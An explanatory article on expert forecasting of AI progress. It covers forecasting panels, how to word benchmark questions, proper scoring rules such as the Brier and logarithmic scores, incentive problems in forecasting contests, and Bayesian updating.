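# Updating, scoring and combining expert forecasts of AI progress

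## What a panel of AI forecasters does

Forecasting AI progress means stating in numbers what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Some forecasts come from models that extend a trend in computing power or test scores, and many others come from people. An organiser recruits AI researchers, economists, policy specialists or practised forecasters, asks them all the same questions and records their answers as probabilities. Strictly, such a group is a panel only if the organiser goes back to the same people over time, but people also use the word for groups that met once.

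Each cycle begins when someone writes a question precise enough to have a definite answer. The panel members give numerical forecasts, often with a few paragraphs of reasons, and some revise them when news arrives. Eventually the organiser has to judge how good the forecasts were, and anyone who wants to use them has to combine a few hundred different answers into one. Most of the techniques for these steps predate the current interest in AI and were designed for other kinds of question.

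### Probabilities, percentiles and resolution

A probability forecast is a stated chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. For example, a forecaster might be asked, "Will any AI system score at least 50% on benchmark X by 31 December next year?" A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and a system's score is the share it gets right. A forecast of 30% means the forecaster thinks failure is more than twice as likely as success. If she later raises it to 35%, she has made an update of 5 percentage points.

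When the answer to a question is a quantity or a date, the forecaster gives percentiles, because a single number would not show how unsure she is. She thinks the answer has a 10% chance of falling below her 10th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below her 50th (the median) and a 90% chance of falling below her 90th. For the highest score that any system will have reached on benchmark X by the end of next year, she might give 35% as her 10th percentile, 44% as her median and 58% as her 90th.

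These answers must be consistent with each other. If she sees a 30% chance that the top score will be 50% or more, then her 70th percentile for the top score is 50%, even if nobody has asked her for it. It also follows that her 30th percentile for the date when a system first reaches 50% is 31 December next year. Her median date must be later, and her 90th percentile could be decades away. If she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that no system will ever reach 50%, she has no 90th percentile for the date.

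Resolution means deciding the answer to a question under rules fixed in advance. The rules for the invented question might specify a public leaderboard and a closing time. If the top score on the leaderboard is 52% at that time, the question resolves "yes".

The fact that the event happened does not show that the forecast of 30% was wrong. Someone who says 30% expects such events to happen three times in ten, and this may have been one of the three. Only a collection of forecasts can show how good a forecaster is, by measuring her calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she has given 30% to a hundred events, about thirty of them should occur. Discrimination is how well her probabilities distinguish events that happen from events that do not. She discriminates well if she gives an average of 70% to the events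 that happen and 10% to the others, and not at all if she gives an average of 30% to both.

A forecaster can be well calibrated but unable to tell which events are more likely, or the reverse. If three of ten questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answered 30% to all ten is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help readers tell which three to expect. A colleague who gave 70% to those three and 10% to the other seven was a little too cautious, because all three happened and none of the seven did. He is less well calibrated than she is, but most readers would prefer his forecasts.

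### Where the methods come from

Much of what organisers know about running such panels comes from a competition unrelated to AI. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid university teams to find the best ways of getting forecasts from a crowd and combining them. According to a US government page on *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, IARPA's name for the effort, the goal was to make forecasts of world events more accurate, precise and timely. The programme consisted of four tournaments over four years. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter by members of one of the teams, gives the number of competing teams as five, while AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives it as six.

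Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA declared it the winner after the second year, cut off the other university groups and helped fund its research for two more years. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them nearly 500 questions, according to Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, by Pavel Atanasov, a former postdoctoral scholar on the project. The questions included whether Angela Merkel would win the 2013 German election and whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012. The volunteers made more than a million forecasts over the four years.

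Some volunteers did much better than the rest, and the project called them superforecasters. To earn the label, a volunteer had to be consistently accurate across dozens of questions over at least nine months. Atanasov writes that the superforecasters outdid even intelligence analysts with access to classified information, though he was himself a member of the winning team. He also reports that the best forecasters revised their numbers often and in small steps. It is an open question whether this habit also distinguishes good forecasters of AI.

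The label certifies something fairly narrow. The questions behind it were mostly geopolitical, and they looked, as AI Impacts notes, from some months to a year ahead. A superforecaster on an AI panel therefore brings a proven skill from a neighbouring field. An AI researcher brings knowledge of the subject, usually without any record of forecasting it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each kind of expertise deserves. (Their report, for the research organisation RAND, is itself a product of the times: language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.)

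### Who makes the AI forecasts

Organisers of AI panels have mostly dealt with that uncertainty by asking both kinds of people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did so from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods and whose researchers include Tetlock, gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, in four stages of individual work and debate. It rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament ran once, and its participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two figures, apparently by mistake.

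The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The institute classes them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month's survey has its own theme, such as robotics or labour, so a panellist who answers every month mostly answers new questions. An update in the sense used above can occur only when the institute repeats a question, as it plans to do with many of them.

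LEAP asked its experts for the chance that AI will substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median expert said 60%, a quarter said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. Those quartiles describe disagreement among the experts, not the doubt that one forecaster expresses by giving percentiles of her own. A published chart can easily leave a reader unsure which of the two it shows.

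The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research. It runs the surveys at irregular intervals, including in 2022 and 2023, and has no standing panel, so the median can shift between rounds without any individual changing their mind. The surveys are a main source of AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. Sarma and colleagues report that the median estimate in the 2023 round gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

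Metaculus is a public website where anyone can register and forecast, and it combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction" for each question. Metaculus' *Forecasting Platform*, the site's front page, advertises more than 24,000 questions and 3.89 million predictions over twelve years. The number of people forecasting any one question can still be small, as the questions and projects featured on that page had between 5 and 115 forecasters. Unlike the other three sources, Metaculus lets forecasters revise their forecasts at any time, but nobody chooses who takes part.

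### Late answers and shared causes

Most questions in the IARPA tournaments closed within about a year, so the organisers soon had hundreds of answers. The questions also had little to do with one another (a German election and bird flu in China, for example), so a forecaster who was lucky on one had no particular reason to be lucky on the next. Questions about AI take longer to resolve and are more closely related.

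According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, outcomes were known for only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions more than two and a half years after it ended. The next batch resolves in 2030. Only some of the 38 concern AI progress, which outpaced many of the forecasts, and the others cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology.

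Some forecasts may never be scored. If humans go extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to score forecasts of that event. A question about the top score on a benchmark in 2030 may have no answer if laboratories have stopped running the test by then. This is a real possibility, since leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release (their top scores come so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one system from another). Questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, are hard to score because people disagree about what would count. One XPT question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, which makes it answerable but means that forecasters are partly predicting what Bostrom will say. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm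 it, and the experts gave 9%.

Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on forecasters' record on questions that resolve to judge their forecasts on distant ones. A forecaster who is well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named benchmark by next year may be badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence in general. No predicted date for AGI has yet proved correct, so nobody has a track record on that question.

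The other difficulty is that most of the answers depend on the same few causes. According to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues, frontier AI developers have multiplied the computing power they use for training by roughly four to six each year since 2010. Researchers have found that performance improves with computing power and data along a fairly regular curve, known as a scaling law. More computing power tends to raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading comprehension together, and progress in all three would probably slow if investment dried up.

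A track record is less informative when the questions share a common cause. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten benchmark questions, and 30% is the right probability every time. If the outcomes are independent, there is about a 92% chance that between one and five questions will resolve "yes", and about a six in a million chance that all ten will. If instead one common cause settles all ten, there is a 30% chance that every question resolves "yes", which makes her forecasts look much too low, and a 70% chance that none does, which makes them look too high. Her probabilities were right in both cases, but the ten questions amount to only one test of her forecasting. Real AI questions lie somewhere between full independence and a single common cause. It is hard to say how close they are to the latter, because the case for a common cause rests on how scaling works, not on a measured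 correlation between questions.

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction. Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone makes. After a year of unexpectedly fast progress, the people who expected the most progress will lead the rankings on nearly every question, whether they understood the cause or are habitually optimistic.

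## Writing questions and scoring them once the answer is known

Suppose again that the question is whether any AI system will score at least 50% on benchmark X by 31 December next year. On that day, a laboratory might announce 52% for an unreleased model while the public leaderboard shows 47%. An organiser who did not decide beforehand which figure counts must then do so when each answer would benefit a different half of the panel.

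### Wording a question about a benchmark

Something close to this happened in September 2026, when the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the day of its launch. The scores were for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI built for its own models. A question about whether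 any system would reach 80% that month would have had two defensible answers. Naming the leaderboard as the source would not have helped, because the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from both harnesses.

Other settings also affect scores. In ARC Prize's tests with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI switched on two settings for handling memory (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A question therefore has to specify the benchmark, the set of problems and the test setup.

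A question also needs to specify its source and when to check it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. One was the score of a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. If the post had been used to resolve a question with a threshold of 80% for that score, the answer would have been "yes" at first, then "no", then "yes" again.

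Sometimes the benchmark itself is wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the benchmark FrontierMath. According to a notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were right. A system that correctly solves a problem gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong, so a threshold of 70% may be out of reach even for a perfect system. Epoch released the corrected set on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original set. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. On 31 May, Epoch no longer stood by the old scores and had no new ones, so a question that closed that day would have had no reliable score to settle it. Epoch has kept the first version available,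 so a question that named that version could still have an answer, provided somebody keeps testing new systems on it despite the known errors.

The publisher can also change its calculations while the test stays the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which flattened the curves and lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, the horizons of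 recent models fell by up to 20%.

After the fix, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, one minute short of the 12-hour threshold that a question writer might well have picked. The estimate is not precise to the minute. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. A forecaster who answers a question about METR's figure is forecasting METR's choices as well as the model's ability, and she should leave some probability for a revision.

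METR might also publish nothing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it may skip some releases entirely and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nor do the tasks stay the same: METR had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 in January, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A usable question covers such cases in advance, perhaps like this:

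> Will ARC Prize's leaderboard show a score of at least 90% on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private set, with the Standard harness and at any reasoning setting, at 12:00 UTC on 30 June 2027? Any model counts, including models the public cannot use. If ARC Prize corrects the set, only scores on the corrected set count from the day it publishes them. If ARC Prize stops publishing Standard harness scores, the highest one it has published by then counts.

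Many organisers would instead cancel the question if the benchmark disappeared, but this changes the probability an honest forecaster should report. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that some system will pass the threshold. She also expects the publisher to withdraw the benchmark in half of those cases, because it has become too easy, and never otherwise. Of every 100 possible futures, 40 contain a success, but the organiser cancels the question in 20 of them. That leaves 20 successes among 80 scored futures, so her best answer is 25%. Readers who take this as her view of AI progress will think she is more sceptical than she is. Scoring the question on the last published result avoids some of the problem, though it counts a system that nobody tested as a failure.

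### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Once the question has resolved, the organiser can compare each forecast with the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is based on the squared error. For a yes-or-no question it is

2(1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. It runs from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence in the wrong one. (Some researchers leave out the factor of 2, so their scores run from 0 to 1.) The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of f. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. Reversing its sign turns it into a penalty, which is easier to compare with the Brier score.

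| Probability given to the correct answer | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 1.96 | 4.61 |

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting what she believes (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2022, *Surrogate Scoring Rules*).

The proof for the Brier score takes only a few lines. Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability p and reports q. With probability p the event happens and she scores 2(1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and she scores 2q². Her expected score is therefore

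2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q² = 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)².

She cannot change the first term on the right, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, she expects a score of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, she adds 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 and expects 0.50, the same score as someone who answers 50% to everything.

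Absolute error fails this test, though it looks just as reasonable. A forecaster who reports 70% loses 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it does not. If 70% is her true belief, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she reports 100% instead, she loses nothing if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so her expected loss is only 0.30. The best report is 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below 50%, so scoring a panel by absolute error would encourage forecasters to round every probability to 0% or 100%.

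The two proper rules treat small probabilities differently, which matters for forecasts of rare disasters. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, her expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than that of someone who says 1%, and no realistic number of questions would separate them. Her expected logarithmic penalty is about 25% worse. However, the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens makes a forecaster's average infinitely bad. An organiser who uses it has to forbid forecasts of 0% and 100% or accept that one careless entry can decide the ranking.

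### Scores for dates and quantities

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that absolute error is a proper scoring rule when the forecaster is reporting the median of a quantity. This also explains why it fails with probabilities. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, and its probability is 70%, the median outcome is 1, so the rule leads the forecaster to report 1 instead of 0.7.

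With a small change, the rule for scoring a median can score any percentile. The penalty for a median is half the absolute error, whether the outcome is above or below it. For other percentiles, the penalty depends on the direction of the error. If the outcome is above the reported percentile, the penalty is the distance multiplied by the percentile (as a fraction). If it is below, the penalty is the distance multiplied by one minus that fraction. This is called the pinball loss. Suppose a forecaster gives 2030 as her median and 2040 as her 90th percentile for the year when a system first passes some test, and a system passes it in 2027. Her median was three years too late, so its penalty is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Her 90th percentile was thirteen years above the outcome, so its penalty is 0.1 × 13 = 1.3. If the system had instead passed in 2045, the 90th percentile would have been only five years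 off, but its penalty would have been 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because she had given only a 10% chance to dates after 2040.

A forecaster minimises her expected loss under this rule by reporting her true 90th percentile. Moving her answer one year later reduces her loss by 0.9 if the outcome falls above it and increases her loss by 0.1 if the outcome falls below. The move lowers her expected loss as long as she thinks the chance of a later outcome is more than 10%, and at her true 90th percentile that chance is exactly 10%. The rule also discourages overly wide ranges. A 90th percentile of 2100 would have given a loss of 7.3 when the event came in 2027. Because the loss is in the units of the question, an organiser has to rescale it before averaging across questions measured in years and in percentage points.

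Part of a date forecast can be scored before the event happens. Suppose our forecaster gave 2026 as her 10th percentile and a colleague gave 2028. If nothing has happened by the end of 2028, his loss on that percentile will be 0.2 lower than hers, whenever the event happens after that. But if their medians were 2035 and 2060, nobody can yet tell which was better. The organiser can also split a date forecast into yes-or-no questions, one for each year. Her 10% chance of the event by the end of 2026 then gets a Brier score of 0.02 when that question resolves "no". Such scores are evidence about the early part of the forecast, but provide almost none about the rest. The rest can be scored before the answer is known, but only with further assumptions.

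Scoring only the questions that have already resolved favours forecasters who expect fast progress, because a question such as "Will a system do this by the end of 2030?" can resolve "yes" in 2027 but cannot resolve "no" before the end of 2030. Suppose an organiser has ten such questions, that 30% is the right probability for each, and that two of the events have happened by 2028. If he scores just those two, a forecaster who said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.98 on each (lower is better), while one who says 90% to everything gets 0.02. The second forecaster will look much better until the deadline, when the other eight questions also count. The organiser can avoid this by waiting for the deadline or by scoring every question year by year, including those still open.

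### Scoring a forecast that changes

Forecasters who can revise their forecasts at any time may make several on the same question. Scoring only the last one would reward them for waiting until the answer was obvious. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Good Judgment Project scored every day instead. Each forecast stayed in force until the forecaster changed it, and her score on the question was the average of her daily Brier scores.

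For example, a forecaster might join a question that stays open for 100 days on day 21, with a forecast of 30%, and raise it to 60% on day 61. If the question resolves "yes", she scores 0.98 on each of her first 40 days and 0.32 on each of the last 40. For the 20 days before she joined, the project filled in the average score of the other forecasters in her experimental group. If that average was 0.60, her overall score is 0.64. Had she made the same revision on day 41, her score would have improved to about 0.51, so she gains by reacting early. Joining late makes no difference to her score unless she could have beaten the average on the days she missed.

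The project also filled in the group's average when somebody skipped a whole question, because forecasters could otherwise improve their scores by answering only easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show mathematically how strong this incentive is. On the scale from 0 to 2, a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.32 should avoid every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because answering would worsen her average in expectation. Readers most need help with these uncertain questions.

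For its analysis of skill, the project dropped the filled-in scores and standardized the real ones within each question. It subtracted the average score of all forecasters on the question and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores were. Suppose the average is 0.05 on an easy question, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.60 on a hard question, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A forecaster who scores 0.04 on the easy question is 0.2 standard deviations better than average. If she scores 0.40 on the hard question, she is a full standard deviation better than average, so she gets more credit for the hard question even though her raw score there is ten times as high.

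Standardized scores are useful for comparing forecasters after a question resolves, but risky as a basis for rewards. Subtracting the average score does no harm, but the standard deviation depends on how the question resolves. If most forecasts are close to 5%, the scores will be about 19 times as spread out after a "yes" as after a "no". Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for a low forecast when the answer is "yes", so a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.3%. For the same reason, Witkowski and colleagues warn against dividing scores by any factor that varies with the outcome.

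Averaging daily scores can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs when a question can close early. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time and otherwise will not happen within the year. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they are only 2 of the 52 weeks averaged. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. Most questions about whether AI will reach some level by a deadline can close early in this way, because they resolve as soon as a system succeeds. The solution is to divide the sum of the daily scores by the number of days the question was due to stay open, rather than the number it actually stayed open. Each day then carries the same weight whatever happens, but questions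 that close early count for less.

The IARPA tournaments had this flaw. The company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem at the time and that other participants had voted against correcting it. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that the faulty rule influenced some of the project's findings about combining forecasts, though they guess the effect is small.

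### Prizes, reputations and effort

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But many forecasters want to win, and a contest can reward them for misreporting. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters competing for a single prize, which goes to the better score. The first believes an event has a probability of 80%, and the second believes 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80% even though her expected score gets worse.

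When a contest rewards only the top few places, forecasters can improve their chances of winning by misreporting their beliefs. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball games, told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times. The forecasters who most often reached the top five were skilled people who took the question where their forecast was closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Honest forecasters of equal skill reached the top five least often of the four types simulated, behind even unskilled forecasters, some of whom were lucky.

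Forecasters are less tempted to distort an answer when there are more questions, because a gamble on any one of them matters less. In another set of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, which used numerical questions, the gain from distorting a single answer mostly disappeared with about ten questions. Those questions were independent, however. If a year's AI questions all depend on the pace of progress, a forecaster can gamble on all of them at once by shading every answer towards fast progress, and adding more questions of the same kind does little to reduce the effect of that gamble.

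Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest which picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Their remedy is a lottery. For a single question with n forecasters, each forecaster's chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus half the Brier score, so that higher is better. The chances always add up to 1. Since the others' scores are out of her hands, the only way to raise her expected chance is to raise her own expected score, and a proper rule ensures that she does this by being honest. In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time if she says so and 49.4% if she reports 95%. With several questions, the organiser averages the chances across them. This works even if the questions are closely related.

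The drawback is that skill makes little difference to who wins. No forecaster's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster on a panel of 100 would win at most 2% of the time. A second version of the mechanism holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but that number has to be enormous. On a panel of 100, someone whose average score is 0.05 above the others' could expect about 105 wins in 10,000 questions, against 100 for a typical rival, a difference that luck would easily outweigh. The second version also assumes that the questions are independent and that forecasters believe they are. Witkowski and colleagues show that no mechanism can reliably find the best forecaster if every question is in effect a copy of the first. For AI panels, the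 first version is therefore a fair way to award a prize but does little to identify the most skilled forecasters.

A lottery also doesn't change rewards that the organiser does not control. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers a flat $150 or $250 in gift certificates per season for forecasting on at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy. But it listed the fifty most accurate forecasters in each group on a leaderboard and named the top 2% superforecasters, a title that can help a career. Sempere and Lawsen observe that people who enter several contests can take risks in all of them and advertise only the ones that went well. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous. An AI researcher who has spent years arguing in public that AGI is near, or that it is a fantasy, probably cares more about the reputation tied to that position than about a few points on a Brier score.

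These problems are worse for questions that take years to resolve. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster near the top of one platform about a question on whether the US government would sue a large technology company by early 2025. He wrote that a "yes" could earn him points soon, while a "no" would probably take five years, and by then he would not care. Competition can also discourage forecasters from sharing the written reasons that make forecasts useful. A top-ten forecaster on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that he commented less than he used to, especially in contests with prize money, because sharing what he knew helped his rivals.

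Finally, an honest forecaster may not have thought very hard. Proper scoring rules penalise small errors lightly, because the penalty depends on the square of the error. Suppose an expert would settle on 70% after a day's reading but enters 60% after a minute's thought. If 70% is the right probability, her expected Brier score is worse by 0.02. If the organiser paid $100 per point, the day's reading would earn her an extra $2 on average. Sempere and Lawsen make the same objection to lotteries in which good forecasts add only a few tickets, arguing that people may simply enter the community median. They do not measure effort, so how hard unpaid experts on AI panels work remains unknown.

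## Deciding how far to move a forecast when news arrives

After a forecaster enters an honest 30% for benchmark X, a laboratory may report a better score, a rival may delay its next model, or three months may pass without news. Each time, she has to decide whether to move her forecast by one percentage point, by fifty, or not at all. Probability theory determines the size of the change, but only after she has judged how informative the news is.

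### Bayes' rule

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A forecast of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Under Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this news if the answer will be "yes", divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer will be "no". To turn odds back into a probability, she divides them by one plus themselves.

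A forecaster might give a 30% chance that some system will score 50% on benchmark X by the deadline, and then see a laboratory announce a score of 40%. If she thinks such an announcement had a 60% chance of coming by now if some system will reach 50% in time, and a 40% chance if none will, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Her odds rise from 0.43 to 0.64, and her forecast rises to 39%. If she instead puts those chances at 50% and 5%, the likelihood ratio is 10 and her forecast should rise to 81%. Small steps suit only weak evidence, so moving to just 39% in the second case would ignore most of the evidence.

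How far a forecaster should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no. News that she would have expected equally under either answer has a ratio of 1 and should not change her forecast, however many headlines it gets. The size of the change also depends on her starting forecast. A ratio of 1.5 raises a 30% forecast by about nine percentage points, but a 2% forecast by only about one.

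Ratios from separate pieces of news multiply. Six announcements with a ratio of 1.5 each would take her from 30% to 83%, slightly further than the single strong piece of news would. Multiplying is valid only if each announcement would still be informative to someone who knew the answer to the question and had seen the other five, so six articles about the same announcement count as one piece of news.

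### The next forecast should average out to the current one

Before the laboratory announces anything, the forecaster can work out how she would react. With the weaker evidence, the chance of an announcement is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46%, and it would raise her forecast to 39%. The chance of no announcement is 54%, and that would lower her forecast to 22%. Weighted by those chances, the two forecasts average exactly 30%. With the stronger evidence, her forecast has an 18.5% chance of rising to 81% and an 81.5% chance of falling to 18%, and the average is again 30%.

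This must hold because, if she expected her forecast next month to average 35%, she would already have grounds for saying 35% today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* argues that she must expect equal weights of evidence for and against a belief, whether that weight comes from how likely the evidence is or how strong it is.

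The property also limits how confidently a sceptic can expect to raise her forecast later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but thinks there is a one in four chance that she will put it at 10% in a few years should put it at 2.5% or more now.

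### Why a forecast can still drift

If a forecast is a martingale, its expected next value equals its current value, but most updates can still go in the same direction. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that a laboratory's chief executive will resign suddenly within twelve months, with the same risk in every month. The chance of no resignation is 0.7 over the year, so it is the twelfth root of 0.7, or 97.1%, over one month. If the first month passes without a resignation, the forecast should fall to 27.9%. There is a 2.9% chance that the chief executive resigns that month and the forecast rises to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts average 30%. After six months without a resignation, the forecast should be 1 − √0.7, or about 16%.

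A steadily falling forecast (30%, 28%, 26%, 23% and so on) can be reasonable, though anyone who saw only the record might think the forecaster was slow to accept the obvious. If she had gone straight to 0%, she would have been badly wrong in three years out of ten. Gregory Lewis defended such records in a May 2022 forum post, *Rational predictions often update predictably*.

A forecast can drift even without a deadline. A forecaster at 80% expects the next evidence to favour "yes", because "yes" is probably true. If the evidence points the right way 60% of the time, she has a 56% chance of rising to 86% and a 44% chance of falling to 73%. She is more likely to move up than down, but the move up would be slightly smaller.

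The chance of reaching a benchmark threshold is rarely the same every month. If only two models due in the autumn have any chance of reaching 50%, a spring without news is no evidence against them, and the forecast should stay near 30% until they appear rather than drop by a habitual two points a month.

### Testing revisions without knowing the right answer

Nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for real news, so an organiser cannot mark each revision right or wrong. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only the forecasts. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when the forecast is 50%, and zero when the forecast is 0% or 100%. For a rational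 forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news she receives.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows p before the news arrives, and q averages out to p, so the right-hand side averages zero. If the test fails, too much movement implies that forecasts tend to slide back towards 50%, while too little implies that they tend to keep moving away from it. A step that starts at exactly 50% adds nothing to the right-hand side, so the test cannot detect errors there.

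Atanasov and colleagues illustrate updating with an invented forecaster who says 25%, then 45%, then 9%. If the question resolves "no", her last step is from 9% to 0%. Her movement is then 0.20² + 0.36² + 0.09² = 0.178, close to her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188. If it resolves "yes", her last step is 91 points and her movement is 0.998, more than five times her initial uncertainty, even though her reasoning is the same.

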